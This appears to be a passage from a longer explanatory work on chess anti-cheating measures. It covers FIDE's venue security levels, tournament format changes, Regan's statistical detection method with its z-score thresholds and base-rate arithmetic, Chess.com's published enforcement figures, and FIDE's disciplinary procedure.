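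Nickel organised a trial of this scoring as a tie-break, starting on 15 November 2025 with 13 titled players and 78 games. Rutar gave $2,000 in prize money. He expects White's first-move advantage to count for more, so that White will have less reason to choose lifeless openings and Black will be pleased with an equal draw.

Readers who commented on Nickel's article had doubts. One pointed out that the player with less material is sometimes winning, and predicted that players would stop sacrificing pieces, which would make draws even more common. Another expected longer games, because a player a pawn down would carry on in the hope of winning it back. Nickel warned that the first results would take months, and a correspondence tournament can last for years, so it will take a long time to find out who was right.

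A second experiment, also from November 2025, changes the starting position. Engine tournaments also had too many draws, and the Top Chess Engine Championship reduced them by starting games from risky, unbalanced openings. The ICCF event uses similar openings with players rated around 2500. Harvey Williamson, one of the participants, welcomed the event in a forum thread started by Uski (2025), *ICCF tries to value draws*, and predicted that 99% of the games would not be draws.

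If he is right, there will be plenty of wins, but they may not show who is better. An opening that is bad enough for Black will lose against any competent opponent with an engine, so two equally good players would each win with White. A less unbalanced opening might lead to another draw. The organisers need positions close to the boundary between a win for White and a draw, where better analysis can change the result.

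## Changing the format and guarding the venue

Chess organisers banned engine help during play. They also changed event formats so that players had fewer chances to consult an engine and gained less from preparing with one, and they guarded the playing hall. The format changes were mostly cheap and few players still argue about them, but guarding the hall has cost more and caused bitter quarrels.

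### Adjournments

For most of the 20th century, organisers adjourned long games, usually overnight. The sealed move kept the player whose turn it was from having the whole break to choose a move. Before leaving, that player wrote down a move without playing it and sealed it in an envelope, which the arbiter kept. When play resumed, the arbiter opened the envelope, made the move on the board and started the opponent's clock. This meant that during the break neither player knew what position they would face at their next turn.

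Foley writes in *Calling time on adjournments* that leading players had paid assistants who analysed adjourned positions through the night. Adjourned games had therefore always involved outside help, and engines made that help far better. Overnight, an engine can find the best reply to every plausible sealed move, and when few pieces are left, its analysis may reach the end of the game. A reader commenting on Foley's article recalled a player whose engine had found an immediate win in an adjourned position, and whose opponent did not turn up for the second session.

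Even an engine weaker than the world champion could help a player analyse an adjourned game overnight. In the mid-1990s, two rival organisations ran separate world championships. The 1995 match had no adjournments, and FIDE's 1996 match was the last to have them, a year before Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

Organisers still needed a way to finish long games. They shortened the time limits, and digital clocks let them add an increment, a few extra seconds for every move a player makes. If each player starts with B minutes and receives i seconds per move, a game of N moves by each side lasts at most

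2 × (B + N × i/60) minutes.

If each player has 45 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, a 60-move game takes at most two and a half hours, and a 100-move game three hours and ten minutes. Organisers can predict when nearly all games will end, and players always have at least a few seconds for a move.

Engines are not the only reason games have become faster. For 2026, FIDE agreed to count some events with these 45-minute limits towards its standard ratings, which it had reserved for slower games. It cited the views of players, organisers and partners after a trial in late 2025.

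Some English leagues kept adjournments long after engines had made them unfair. Foley, the president of Kingston Chess Club, was campaigning against them in about 2021. League matches around London start after work, and sessions last at most three hours. Some players refuse to use increments, and captains who need those players give way. When the English Chess Federation tried to end adjournments, several leagues with influence in its council blocked the change.

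In the Surrey league, the visiting player had to offer at least two ways of ending an unfinished game, and the home player chose one. The options were an adjournment, a quick finish the same evening, and adjudication, in which an outsider judges who would have won. Foley describes the adjudicator as "a remote master with a silicon friend". An adjourned game might not resume for weeks, and some players gave up a good position to avoid the journey. Surrey gave the envelope containing the sealed move to the opponent, who might read it, while the Thames Valley league left it with the player who had sealed it, who might change the move. FIDE does not rate games played under these conditions.

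Go has kept adjournments at a much higher level of play. Games in major Japanese title matches still take two days, with a sealed move in between, even though programs have been stronger than every professional for years. An organiser who keeps the overnight break has to trust the players or supervise them at night as well.

### The fifty-move rule

Computers also led FIDE to change the fifty-move rule, for a reason unrelated to cheating, and FIDE later reversed the change. The rule lets a player claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. This prevents someone who cannot win from playing on until the opponent is exhausted.

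The rule assumes that 50 moves are enough to win any winning position. Early in the 20th century, analysts found endings that seemed to need more. In 1928, FIDE allowed twice the theoretical number of moves in such cases. Analysts thought that a rook and bishop might need 66 moves to beat a rook, so players got 132, although the true maximum is 59.

In 1984, FIDE extended the 50-move limit to 100 moves for three endings. One of them did not need the extension, because two grandmasters had shown in 1979 that it could be won in just under 50 moves. Meanwhile, the computer scientist Ken Thompson was using the chess machine Belle to analyze endings exhaustively. He found many more that took over 50 moves to win, often through moves that looked random and human experts could not explain. In 1989, FIDE lowered the limit to 75 moves and applied it to six endings.

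FIDE then went back to 50 moves for every position, though accounts differ on when. One gives 1992, and others say only that the 1989 version lasted "a year or so" or "a few years". A copy of the 1992 rules has even older wording, which let organisers announce exceptions before an event. The 50-move limit certainly applied to all positions by 2001.

The list would have been hard to keep up to date. By 2008, computers had found a position in which the winning side needs 517 moves just to reach a simpler winning ending. Longer limits would have kept players at the board for hours pursuing wins that hardly any human could find. The uniform rule sometimes prevents a win that is only a move away. At the 2024 World Rapid Championship, Hikaru Nakamura was about to checkmate Alexander Donchenko, who claimed a draw because exactly 50 moves had passed.

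Unlike over-the-board chess, ICCF correspondence chess lets players claim a win from an endgame tablebase once seven or fewer pieces remain, even if the win would take more than 50 moves. The over-the-board rule allows for what people can do in one sitting, but correspondence players can both look up the tablebase result anyway, so their rule follows it.

### Delaying the broadcast

Tournaments show their games live on the internet, so an accomplice anywhere can enter the position into an engine and send back a move. Delaying the broadcast makes this advice out of date. The European Chess Union's *European Anti-cheating rules* require a 15-minute delay at the main European championships. If each player takes two minutes a move, both will have made three or four more moves before the accomplice sees the position.

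Cheats can get around the delay by spending more than 15 minutes on a critical move, although this uses up a lot of their time. The delay also doesn't stop an accomplice inside the hall, or a player who looks at a phone in the toilet and already knows the position. Organisers therefore combine it with searches and restrictions on spectators. The delay places very little burden on the tournament, and the only drawback for most people watching at home is that they see the moves later than those in the hall.

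### Chess960

Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, which removes most of the advantage of preparing openings with an engine. The former world champion Bobby Fischer launched it in Buenos Aires on 19 June 1996.

In Chess960, both sides start with the same arrangement, with the bishops on squares of opposite colours and the king between the rooks. There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to place the bishops, then 6 squares for the queen and 10 ways to place the knights on two of the remaining five squares. The rooks and king fill the last three squares in a fixed order. This gives 16 × 6 × 10 = 960 starting positions. Fischer thought this many was enough to stop players from planning their opening moves in advance, according to FIDE's *History of Chess960*.

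Fischer objected to memorisation in general. The Chess Variant Pages' *The birth of Fischer Random Chess* reports that he said creativity and talent would matter more than memorisation and analysis in the new game. ChessBase's *Quo vadis Fischer Random Chess* quotes him saying he invented it "to keep chess going". Engines have since strengthened his case, because any professional can now use them to get reliable opening analysis.

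FIDE held world championships in Chess960 in 2019 and 2022. In January 2026, it agreed with a private company, Freestyle Chess, to hold the first joint championship, with eight players and $300,000 in prizes (FIDE, 2026). "Freestyle" here is another name for Chess960 and doesn't refer to the earlier freestyle tournaments that allowed engines. At the event in February, the organisers drew a new starting position for each round, excluding the standard one, and used it for every game in that round (FIDE, 2026). That September, FIDE's member federations approved plans for a separate Chess960 rating system (ChessBase, *Main decisions of the FIDE General Assembly 2026*, 2026).

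Shuffling the pieces does not make cheating during a game harder. An engine can analyse an unfamiliar starting position as easily as a familiar one, and a player without prepared moves may gain even more from its help. Chess960 events therefore need the same supervision as other tournaments.

### FIDE's protection levels

FIDE's *Fair Play Protection Measures* (2024) divide over-the-board tournaments into three levels. In the table below, a round-robin is a tournament in which everyone plays everyone else.

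| Level | Main events covered | Fair-play staff | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | FIDE world events; major continental championships; prize funds over €100,000; round-robins with an average rating of 2650 or more | A separate team, with one specialist for every 50 or 100 players | Scanning, secure storage for devices, checks during and after games |
| Increased | National championships; events where players can earn titles; prize funds of €15,000 or more; round-robins averaging 2500 or more | At least one specialist; one per 100 players recommended | Suitable scanning devices, monitored areas, checks where reasonable |
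| Standard | National youth championships; all other FIDE-rated events | One named person, who may also be an arbiter | At least one device from FIDE's list |

The listed devices range from magnets and hand-held metal detectors to thermal cameras. For now, FIDE requires the measures only at its world events and events that receive FIDE money, and encourages other organisers to follow them. FIDE's *Anti-Cheating Protection Measures* (2018) had applied to every FIDE-rated tournament, although organisers below the top level could ask for exemptions suited to their size and budget.

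FIDE specifies how many staff are needed to guard a venue, but not how much they cost. For 500 players, its most important events need five specialists and five trained volunteers, and its other world events need three specialists and two trained volunteers. Specialists at the maximum level cannot also work as arbiters, so the organiser has to find and accommodate extra people.

The levels depend partly on the name of the event. All FIDE world events are at the maximum level, including amateur and senior championships, where the players are weaker and the prizes usually smaller. A senior championship may therefore have stricter rules than a professional open with a large prize fund. FIDE's president can lower an event by one level, but only in exceptional circumstances.

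### The 2016 Olympiad and the 2025 World Cup

Chess Daily News' *42nd World Chess Olympiad* (2016) printed the security plan for the Baku Olympiad, a contest between national teams. Players and captains had to arrive half an hour early, walk through airport-style security frames and leave their phones, smart watches and pens in storage. The organisers supplied pens and collected them after each game. About 15 anti-cheating arbiters worked under an official who had no games to supervise.

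Officials planned to scan 30 to 40 players at random during each round, for five to ten seconds each. About 20 of these scans were for the 64 players in the top four matches in the open and women's sections, so each of those players had nearly a one-in-three chance of being scanned in any round. Officials also planned to search another five to ten players more thoroughly after their games. A statistical program checked the moves in every game, and officials gave priority to players it marked as suspicious.

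The security had gaps in practice. Participants complained that phones kept ringing in the hall, particularly among the FIDE president's entourage, and found that a person could get an object past the metal detector by handing it around the side.

Players had to tell the arbiter whenever they left the playing area, even to use the toilet, and some signed a petition calling this humiliating. The chief arbiter accepted only their practical objection, that the arbiter they had to tell was not always there. The English grandmaster Nigel Short ignored a request for a scan when he had about half an hour left to make 20 moves. He received a warning after the game, although the plan called for players who refused checks to lose.

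In the fourth round, officials found an electronic device on a Japanese player who had just won. They changed the result to a loss, which also changed the score of the team match. A quick look at the device revealed no running chess program. The chief arbiter said that possession alone broke the rule, but without evidence of cheating, any penalty beyond the lost game would be a double punishment.

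The organisers of the 2025 World Cup in Goa paid more attention to fans and journalists. Nair (2025), in *FIDE World Cup 2025*, reported that they could enter the hall only during set periods. They could bring phones in for the first period, which lasted half an hour, but after that had to hand in all electronics at the door. Anyone who left could not return until the next period.

M. S. Gopakumar, a former Indian Air Force officer, led a fair-play team of nine. They started checking the hall nearly two hours before play and screened the players as they arrived. Some of their equipment could find only devices that were transmitting wireless signals. Non-linear scanners respond to the semiconductors in electronic circuits, so they can find a device that is switched off. The official broadcast had a 15-minute delay.

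The team also counted how often each player went to the toilet or fetched water. Gopakumar told Nair that observation was the key. He had exposed two cheating schemes at Indian tournaments, and said he had caught the players by noticing their unusual posture at the board.

Neither event shows how much cheating the checks prevented, because a potential cheat who leaves a device at home because of the scanners looks the same as an honest player.

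### Losing a game for carrying a device

FIDE penalises players for carrying a phone, even if they do not use it. A rule against use alone would be nearly impossible to enforce because arbiters cannot follow players into a toilet cubicle. The disadvantage is that forgetful players can receive the same penalty as cheats.

At the 2022 world under-20 championship, a routine search found earbuds in the jacket of Priyanka Nutakki, an Indian player who had just won her sixth-round game. Officials gave the point to her opponent, who later won the championship, and expelled Nutakki from the tournament. ChessTech's *Trust was yesterday* says there was no sign that she had cheated, but points out that earbuds could receive advice from an accomplice.

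The risk earbuds pose is a good reason to ban them and to take away the point. The case for barring Nutakki from the remaining rounds is weaker, since officials could have searched her before each one. In a similar case earlier in Baku, the official imposed only the loss of the game.

ChessTech estimates that thousands of players have lost games because of phones since FIDE banned them in 2003, while officials have caught only a few dozen cheats in over-the-board chess. These figures make the rule look worse than it is because they don't count the cheating it deters. If the ban deterred every would-be cheat from bringing a phone, officials would catch only players who forgot they had one. Still, the figures suggest that most of the players penalized are honest, which is a reason to keep the penalty small when there is no other evidence of cheating.

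FIDE has been moving slowly in that direction. Its Council set up a working group on fair-play sanctions in March 2025 (FIDE, 2026). In January 2026, its rules commission agreed to propose changes to the Laws that would allow "proportionate and flexible sanctions", according to the FIDE Arbiters' Commission's *Recommendations for approval by the 1st FIDE Council 2026* (2026). That August, the Council sent a draft of the new Laws to another working group for further discussion.

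### The dispute over fair-play officials

The fair-play specialists' powers caused as much resentment as the searches. In *Malcolm Pein on Unfair Play*, Pein (2025) argued that FIDE had made a terrible mistake by giving its Fair Play Commission authority over the arbiters. He accepted the need for professional anti-cheating measures and noted general agreement about delayed broadcasts. Pein, the Daily Telegraph's chess correspondent, organises the London Chess Classic, so he knows the organisers' side of the problem and has an interest in it.

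Pein's examples include his own confrontation at the 2022 Olympiad in Chennai. He was chatting to a grandmaster over coffee in a corridor outside the hall when Yuri Garrett, a leading member of the commission, told him to stop and threatened to report him. Pein also described a young member of the fair-play team trying to pull Shakhriyar Mamedyarov, one of the world's strongest players, out of his chair after a game.

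The most detailed complaints came from the World Senior Team Championships in Prague in early 2025. Nigel Povah, who manages England's senior teams, wrote to FIDE that officials had searched two players for about half an hour after a 15-move draw. One of the players had told him this. He had also heard second-hand that officials had in effect strip-searched a woman who had won her first four games. An arbiter quoted in the article complained of long queues, wallet inspections and a ban on hearing aids, which an editor's note places at the 2024 event. The article does not give the officials' version of any of these incidents.

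According to Pein, a group of 13 established organisers wrote to FIDE to say that the extra cost and trouble of the measures were discouraging them from holding FIDE tournaments. He did not say how much the measures had cost them. He wanted the fair-play and arbiters' commissions to merge, with specialists concentrating on new technology and arbiters running the events.

FIDE justifies using the specialists by arguing that cheating damages the credibility of events and makes chess harder to market, as well as harming opponents. Garrett also told ChessTech that "arbiters and fair play officers are two different animals". He thought fewer than ten people in the world really understood anti-cheating work, which requires legal, psychological, statistical and technical knowledge. Paul Tarmann, a sports ethicist in Vienna, told ChessTech that without controls, players would assume others were cheating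 and start cheating too.

Pein argued that there had been hardly any cheating at FIDE events. This doesn't show whether the checks were needed, because effective checks would also keep the number of cases low. His other complaint, about who is in charge, doesn't depend on the amount of cheating, because even a necessary search needs someone with the authority to say that half an hour is too long.

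FIDE removed Garrett as the commission's chairman in early 2025. It later rejected claims that the commission was unwilling to work with arbiters, and denounced personal attacks on the commission's members. But at a meeting in Amsterdam in January 2026, FIDE's president said that the chief arbiter must be the "one captain on the ship". The commissions agreed that chief arbiters have final responsibility for fair play, and that all specialists must qualify as arbiters after a three-year transition. FIDE's *Strengthening chess integrity* (2026) describes arbiters and specialists as parts of one profession. FIDE thus accepted much of Pein's argument about authority but kept the separate commission he wanted to abolish.

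### Cameras for online play

In online chess, the venue is usually the player's home, where organisers cannot install a metal detector or search the next room. At serious online events, they commonly ask players to share their screens and turn on a camera. They may also require a second camera showing the desk and the player's hands from the side or behind. Cameras make it harder to use a phone or a second computer unnoticed, but they do not show the whole room and can easily miss a small earpiece.

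Someone also has to watch the camera feeds, which is practical for a final with eight players but not for the huge number of casual games on the large platforms. Those platforms have to rely mainly on analysing the moves. The FIDE Fair Play Commission's *Fair Play Regulations* lists FIDE's separate fair-play rules for supervised online competitions. FIDE's *FPL Regulations 2024* (2024) apply to official online competitions, and let it monitor private ones that offer prize money or involve top players.

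### What a small event can afford

A club tournament can copy most of the format changes at little cost. If it has digital clocks, it can use increments to finish each game in one session. If it broadcasts its games, it can wait until the round is over to publish them. Chess960 needs only a random draw for the starting position before play.

Phones are harder to deal with, because people need them for the journey home and a small club may have nowhere safe to store them. In 2014 FIDE allowed switched-off phones in bags with small club events in mind, according to ChessBase's *New FIDE anti-cheating rules* (2014). One reader objected even to having to keep phones in a bag, and pointed out that nobody tests for drugs at a local fun run. An organiser who expects honest mistakes could penalise a first offence with a warning or a loss of time instead of the loss of the game.

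FIDE's standard level calls for only one device, and FIDE said in its 2018 guidance that a hand-held metal detector would be enough in most cases. One arbiter would need about 17 minutes to scan 100 players at the ten seconds per check planned for Baku, or less than two minutes to scan ten at random. An arbiter who finds a suspicious object can arrange a private search.

Guarding the venue costs much more once the prize fund reaches €15,000, because FIDE's measures then require a fair-play specialist with no other official role, except in round-robins, where one person may also serve as arbiter. At smaller events, an arbiter can usually handle fair play as well. Non-linear scanners, guards and permanent search booths make little sense for a club evening with no prize money, but the arbiter can still keep spectators away from the boards and notice who leaves the room whenever the position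 becomes difficult.

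## Detecting computer help from the moves alone

Searches and cameras can miss a small device, but a player who cheats still has to play the engine's moves where everyone can see them. Officials can therefore look for signs of computer help in the record of a game, even years later.

The simplest approach is to count how often a player made the move an engine rates highest. Silvio Danailov, Veselin Topalov's manager, tried this during the 2006 world championship match, after Topalov's team accused Vladimir Kramnik of consulting an engine in his private bathroom. Danailov published the percentages of Kramnik's moves that matched the first choice of the engine Fritz 9. Goldowsky's 2014 magazine profile *How to Catch a Chess Cheater* explains why these figures proved nothing. It was unclear how long Fritz had spent on each move and how many moves were forced, and nobody knew how often an honest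 player of Kramnik's strength would match Fritz's choices anyway.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an International Master, began working on a better method during that match. His method is now the only one FIDE has approved.

### How Regan's method works

Regan predicts how an honest player with a given rating would play the same positions, then measures how far the actual moves differ from that prediction. He prefers at least 200 positions from the player but can work with as few as 20.

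He starts by having an engine evaluate the legal moves in each position. He then uses the differences between the evaluations to estimate the probability that a player will choose each move. If the engine rates three moves almost equally and the rest much lower, each of the three gets about 30%, and all the others share the remaining 10%. If only one move avoids immediate disaster, nearly everyone will find it, so its probability is close to 100%.

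The probabilities also depend on the player's rating, through two numbers that Regan estimated from past games. Sensitivity (s) reflects how well a player notices small differences between moves, and consistency (c) reflects how well the player avoids gross blunders. Stronger players have a lower s and a higher c.

| Rating | s | c |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.082 | 0.515 |
| 2300 | 0.118 | 0.485 |
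| 1900 | 0.154 | 0.455 |

By 2014, Regan had processed more than 200,000 reference games by players rated from 1600 to 2800.

Regan compares the player's moves with the predictions on three measures. Move-matching counts how often the player made the engine's first choice. The engine lists one move first even when two are equally good, so a second measure also counts moves with the same value as the first choice. The third, average scaled difference, measures how much worse the player's moves were than the engine's best. The scaling makes an error count for less when one side is ahead, because people are less accurate in such positions. Regan found that players made 60% to 90% more errors when half a pawn ahead or behind than when the game was level.

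Each measure produces a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the player's result and the result the model predicts for an honest player of that rating. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, give the formula for move-matching. If M is the number of matches, and rᵢ is the predicted probability of the engine's first choice in position i, then

z = (M − Σrᵢ) / √(Σrᵢ(1 − rᵢ)).

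If a player has a 0.5 probability of choosing the engine's first choice in each of 200 positions, the model predicts 100 matches, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A player with 115 matches has a z-score of 2.1, and one with 131 has a z-score of 4.4.

A small sample of positions can expose only blatant cheating. Suppose a player is predicted to match the engine's move in 50% of positions. Matching it in all of 20 positions would give a z-score of 4.5. Over 800 positions, matching it in just 58% would give nearly the same score, 4.3.

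The formula also accounts for the forced moves that made Danailov's percentages hard to interpret. Playing a move that 98% of comparable players would find adds only 0.02 to the gap between actual and predicted matches, while playing one that 10% would find adds 0.9.

Regan finally combines the three z-scores into one. He cannot treat them as independent, because they all come from the same moves, and a player who matches the engine unusually often tends to do well on the other two measures too.

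Regan can also convert a player's moves into a rating, which he calls an Intrinsic Performance Rating. This is useful for comparing players from different eras, but he told Goldowsky that it "does not have forensic standing". A rating calculated from a few games is too imprecise, and it doesn't show how unusual the performance was for that player.

Borislav Ivanov, a Bulgarian rated barely 2200, was one of the best-known early cases. He scored six points out of nine at the Zadar Open in Croatia in December 2012 and beat four grandmasters. Bloggers posted counts of how often his moves matched an engine's, but the Bulgarian federation did not act on them. Regan calculated a z-score of 5.09, which an honest player would reach less than once in five million attempts. The federation suspended Ivanov for four months based on this figure and his refusal to let officials inspect his shoes at later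 tournaments.

### FIDE's thresholds

The FIDE Fair Play Commission's regulations, which took effect on 18 November 2024, set two thresholds for cases with no other evidence and a lower threshold when there is other evidence.

| Use | z-score | Honest players who would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Online chess, no other evidence | 4.25 | About 1 in 94,000 |
| Over-the-board chess, no other evidence | 5.00 | About 1 in 3.5 million |
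| Support for other evidence | 2.50 | About 1 in 161 |

When there is no other evidence, FIDE presumes that a player above the relevant threshold for such cases has cheated. The player must then rebut this in any disciplinary proceedings.

The thresholds still appear to be in force. The three measures and the presumption were already in the previous edition, according to the table of changes from FIDE (2024). FIDE (2025) updated its fair-play definitions and its financial and title regulations in December 2025. The Council decisions published by FIDE (2026) up to 24 November 2026 do not mention a new edition of the main regulations.

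The frequencies in the table assume that honest players' z-scores follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. Regan's student Tamal Biswas tested this for moderately high scores by simulating large open tournaments from a database of real games. The simulations supported Regan's expectation that at least one of 1,000 honest players would very probably reach 3.0. The bell curve gives a 74% chance of this. Checking the curve at 5.00 is much harder because it would take many millions of honest performances. If extreme scores are somewhat more common than the curve predicts, the true chance of an honest player reaching 5.00 could be well above 1 in 3.5 million.

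### From a z-score to the odds of cheating

An honest player has about a 1 in 94,000 chance of reaching the 4.25 threshold. The chance that a player who reached it is honest is a different figure. To work it out, officials also need to know the share of all competitors who cheat (the base rate) and the share of cheats who reach the threshold.

Suppose 100,000 people play online and 1% of them cheat. The test will wrongly flag about one of the 99,000 honest players at a threshold of 4.25, and about 615 at a threshold of 2.50.

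If c is the base rate, p is the share of cheats who reach the threshold, and f is the share of honest players who reach it, the odds that a flagged player cheated are

(c × p) / ((1 − c) × f).

The table applies this to 100,000 players.

| Threshold | Base rate | Cheats who reach it | Flagged cheats | Flagged honest players | Chance that a flagged player cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.25 | 1% | All | 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% |
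| 4.25 | 1% | 10% | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 4.25 | 1% | 1% | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 4.25 | 0.1% | 1% | 1 | 1 | 48% |
| 2.50 | 1% | All | 1,000 | 615 | 62% |
| 2.50 | 1% | 10% | 100 | 615 | 14% |

If cheats start using less help, fewer of them will reach the 4.25 threshold while just as many honest players do, so a flag will be weaker evidence of cheating. The percentages are also averages for everyone above the threshold. A player at 4.3 is less likely to have cheated than the average flagged player, and a player at 6 is more likely.

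FIDE says that a score of 4.25 gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 against fair play, given the observed rate of online cheating. It does not show the calculation, but the first row of the table gives about 945 to 1, so FIDE's figure is consistent with a base rate of about 1% if almost every cheat reaches the threshold. If only a tenth of them do, the odds fall to about 94 to 1, a probability of about 99%. That is at the bottom of the 99% to 99.9% range that FIDE considers sufficient proof.

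The same arithmetic explains why FIDE requires a higher score over the board, where cheating is harder and presumably rarer. If about one player in 3,500 cheated and all of them reached the threshold, the odds that a flagged player had cheated would be 1,000 to 1 at a threshold of 5.00, but only about 27 to 1 at 4.25.

A threshold of 2.50 works poorly for finding cheats among many players, but a score that high can be useful when officials already have a suspect. Suppose an arbiter finds a hidden phone and, on that evidence alone, thinks a particular player is as likely to be guilty as innocent. If half of all cheats score at least 2.50, such a score raises the odds of guilt from even to about 80 to 1.

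This works only if the other evidence is independent of the score. If officials watch a player closely because of a high z-score, they may start to find ordinary trips to the toilet suspicious, and so count the same suspicion twice. A low threshold is less risky for deciding whom to search, as at the 2016 Olympiad, because an honest player loses only a few minutes.

Repeated testing also produces false positives. If officials test 1,000 honest players at 100 tournaments each, they should expect about one false positive at a z-score of 4.25, the same as from testing the 100,000 players in the example once. FIDE's regulations allow a test of a single game, a series of games or several tournaments, so an accuser could search a long career for its most suspicious stretch. A z-score from games chosen this way overstates the evidence unless the analyst allows for all the stretches the accuser could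 have picked.

Turk and Polson propose a test that officials could repeat after every game. Each player has a running score that starts at 1. An unusual game multiplies it by more than 1 and an ordinary game by less than 1. For an honest player these multipliers average no more than 1, so the chance of the score reaching 100 is at most 1%, no matter how many games officials check.

That limit applies to each player separately. Among 99,000 honest players, a 1% error rate would allow up to 990 false positives. To lower the error rate to FIDE's 1 in 94,000, officials would have to wait until the running score reached 94,000. By Turk and Polson's formula for detection time, this would take about two and a half times as many games as the 1% rate requires.

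### Help on only a few moves

All these calculations depend on how many cheats reach the threshold, and those who use little help may never reach it. Turk and Polson measured this for their own test by simulating matches of 40 games, with the player making 40 moves in each. Ivanov played less than a quarter as many games in Zadar.

| Moves with engine help, per game | Chance of detection over 40 games |
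|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | Almost none |
| 8 | 15% |
| 12 | 79% |
| 20 | Almost certain |

A single game is much less informative. Even when the player had help on half the moves, the test rated the assisted game as more suspicious than an honest one only 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The players in this study were synthetic, so the percentages may differ in real tournaments. Regan had reached a similar conclusion about his own method. He told Goldowsky that an isolated move was "almost uncatchable". A few moves out of several hundred hardly change the totals he works with.

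A few engine moves can be enough to change results. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) ran games between two engines set to play at a rating of 1500 and let one receive moves from a full-strength engine. Without help, its average score was about 0.51, slightly over half because it had the white pieces. One well-timed full-strength move per game raised this to 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82.

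The increase from one move is worth about 150 rating points by the Elo formula. Viswanathan Anand had suggested the same figure for a single yes-or-no answer per game, and Regan thought the estimate reliable. The exact agreement is probably a coincidence, because Anand was not talking about engines imitating club players. Keren has not yet tested the effect in games between people. But both estimates suggest that a cheat can gain a lot from far less help than Turk and Polson's test could detect.

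Regan had an idea for these cases, though he had not tested it by 2014. An arbiter would identify a few suspicious moves, and Regan would check only those. Suppose there were five, and in each position the player had four equally good options. The probability of matching the engine's first choice all five times by chance would be 1 in 1,024. The arbiter would have to choose the moves for some other reason than matching the engine, such as the player's return from the toilet just before each one. If the arbiter chose them because they matched, all five would be certain to match.

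An organiser also cannot use a low z-score to clear a player. Turk and Polson say that reporting a negative result as evidence of innocence would be a serious misuse of their test. In their simulation, a player who had help on five moves in every game would nearly always get a negative result.

### What Chess.com publishes

Chess.com has its own detection system, which uses more than 100 features of a player's games along with data about the account. The company keeps the details secret because cheats could use them, but outsiders have seen some of them. A Harvard statistician reviewed the algorithms in 2016, and US Chess endorsed the system in 2020 after statistical experts on its ratings committee reviewed it. Chess.com has also shown the system to leading players, who had to sign confidentiality agreements.

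According to Chess.com's *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*, the site analysed about 20 million games a day in the first three months of 2025 and closed about 314,000 accounts, including 34 that belonged to titled players. It closed around 85% of these accounts without human review. Analysts look at the less clear cases, and a panel that includes experienced titled players decides cases involving other titled players.

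The number of closures has risen since. *The Board Report* (2026), the company's quarterly summary, reports 412,200 closures in the first quarter of 2026, including 40 titled players. That is 31% more than a year earlier, while the number of games rose by 14.5%. The increase could mean more cheating, better detection or a lower threshold for closure, and the published figures don't show which.

Chess.com's account closures give a rough idea of the base rate. The January *Fair Play Update* (2026) reports 152,000 closures that month, or 0.52% of active users. The March *Fair Play Update* (2026) reports 130,000, of which 18 were accounts of titled players. The true share of cheats could be higher, since the system misses some, or lower, if many of the closures were mistakes. Still, 0.52% is close to the 1% that FIDE seems to have used to calculate its odds. With a base rate of 0.52%, and if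 all cheats reached a threshold of 4.25, the odds that a player who reached it was cheating would be about 490 to 1.

Chess.com publishes much less about its errors. It received about 28,000 appeals in the first quarter of 2025 and granted 0.2% of them, or about 56. This rate doesn't measure how many closures were wrong, because about nine in ten closed accounts did not lead to an appeal, and some honest players may have given up or opened a new account. The company also decides the appeals itself, using methods that the player cannot examine, so the low rate could reflect either very accurate detection or a reluctance to overturn decisions.

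The company accepts some false positives. It says that "the rate of false positives detected by our algorithm is intentional", because a much stricter standard would let tens of thousands of cheats continue. It describes the number of false positives as very small but does not give a figure.

Even a tiny error rate affects many people on a platform of this size. The January figures imply about 29 million active users. If Chess.com tested each of them once a month at FIDE's online threshold, it would flag about 310 honest players every month. That would be only 0.2% of the accounts it closed that January, but several thousand people a year. A casual player whose account is wrongly closed loses some games and suffers some embarrassment, but the same mistake could do serious damage to a professional, so it makes sense for the platform to have people review professionals' cases.

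### What the method needs

Regan's calculation assumes that a player's skill is known, but a rating reflects past results and can be too low for a child who is improving quickly. Goldowsky reported in 2014 that about half of cheating cases involved teenagers. Suppose the model uses an outdated rating and predicts that a player will match the engine in 50% of positions, when the true figure is 54%. Over 200 positions, this honest player's chance of reaching 4.25 is about 1 in 1,100, compared with 1 in 94,000 if the rating were accurate. Over 800 positions, it is about 1 in 43. A larger sample normally makes the test more reliable, but here it makes a false positive more likely because the same error affects every position.

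Analysts also need many decisions that they can compare with those of other players. A chess tournament provides a few hundred, each a choice from a list of legal moves. Early moves that match an engine's may show only that the player had prepared the opening, and forced moves also reveal little. A contest in which each person submits one finished piece of work provides far fewer separate decisions, if analysts can identify them at all.

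Finally, the method needs an objective measure of each decision's quality. Chess engines are now so strong that Acher and Esnault (2016), in *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines*, treat engine evaluations as authoritative. In the summer of 2015, they used the free engine Stockfish to evaluate 270 million positions from nearly five million games, which would have taken a single computer about 50 years. Regan, however, found that eng, evaluations were slightly biased against the kinds of moves people make, and he had to recalibrate his model when he changed engines. Still, an engine can rank every legal move in a position from best to worst, and no program can do that for every possible next sentence of a story, so AI-text detectors have to rely on other signs.

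## Judging accusations and setting penalties

A player faces no official consequences for a high z-score, a phone found in a toilet or a rival's suspicion until someone with authority over the player rules on the case. At FIDE, investigators collect the evidence, and a separate ethics commission decides guilt and sets the penalty.

### From complaint to appeal

Under the FIDE Fair Play Commission's regulations, anyone with a FIDE identity number can file a written complaint. During a tournament, the complaint goes to the chief fair-play officer or the chief arbiter, who must warn the complainant about the penalty for a manifestly unfounded complaint. People who complain after the tournament must explain why they waited. The commission can also open a case itself. The time limit is five years for over-the-board games and one year for online events.

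A panel of up to three people then investigates. They look at physical evidence, witnesses' observations and the statistics, and can ask grandmasters for an opinion. If they unanimously find that there was no cheating or that there is too little evidence, they dismiss the complaint. Otherwise, they must give the accused player written notice and a chance to submit statements and documents. The panel reports to the full Fair Play Commission, which votes on whether to send the case to the Ethics and Disciplinary Commission.

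A chamber of the ethics commission, usually with three members, gives the first ruling. A party can appeal to a second chamber within 21 days for a fee of €500. After that, the case can go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a tribunal in Lausanne that hears disputes from most international sports.

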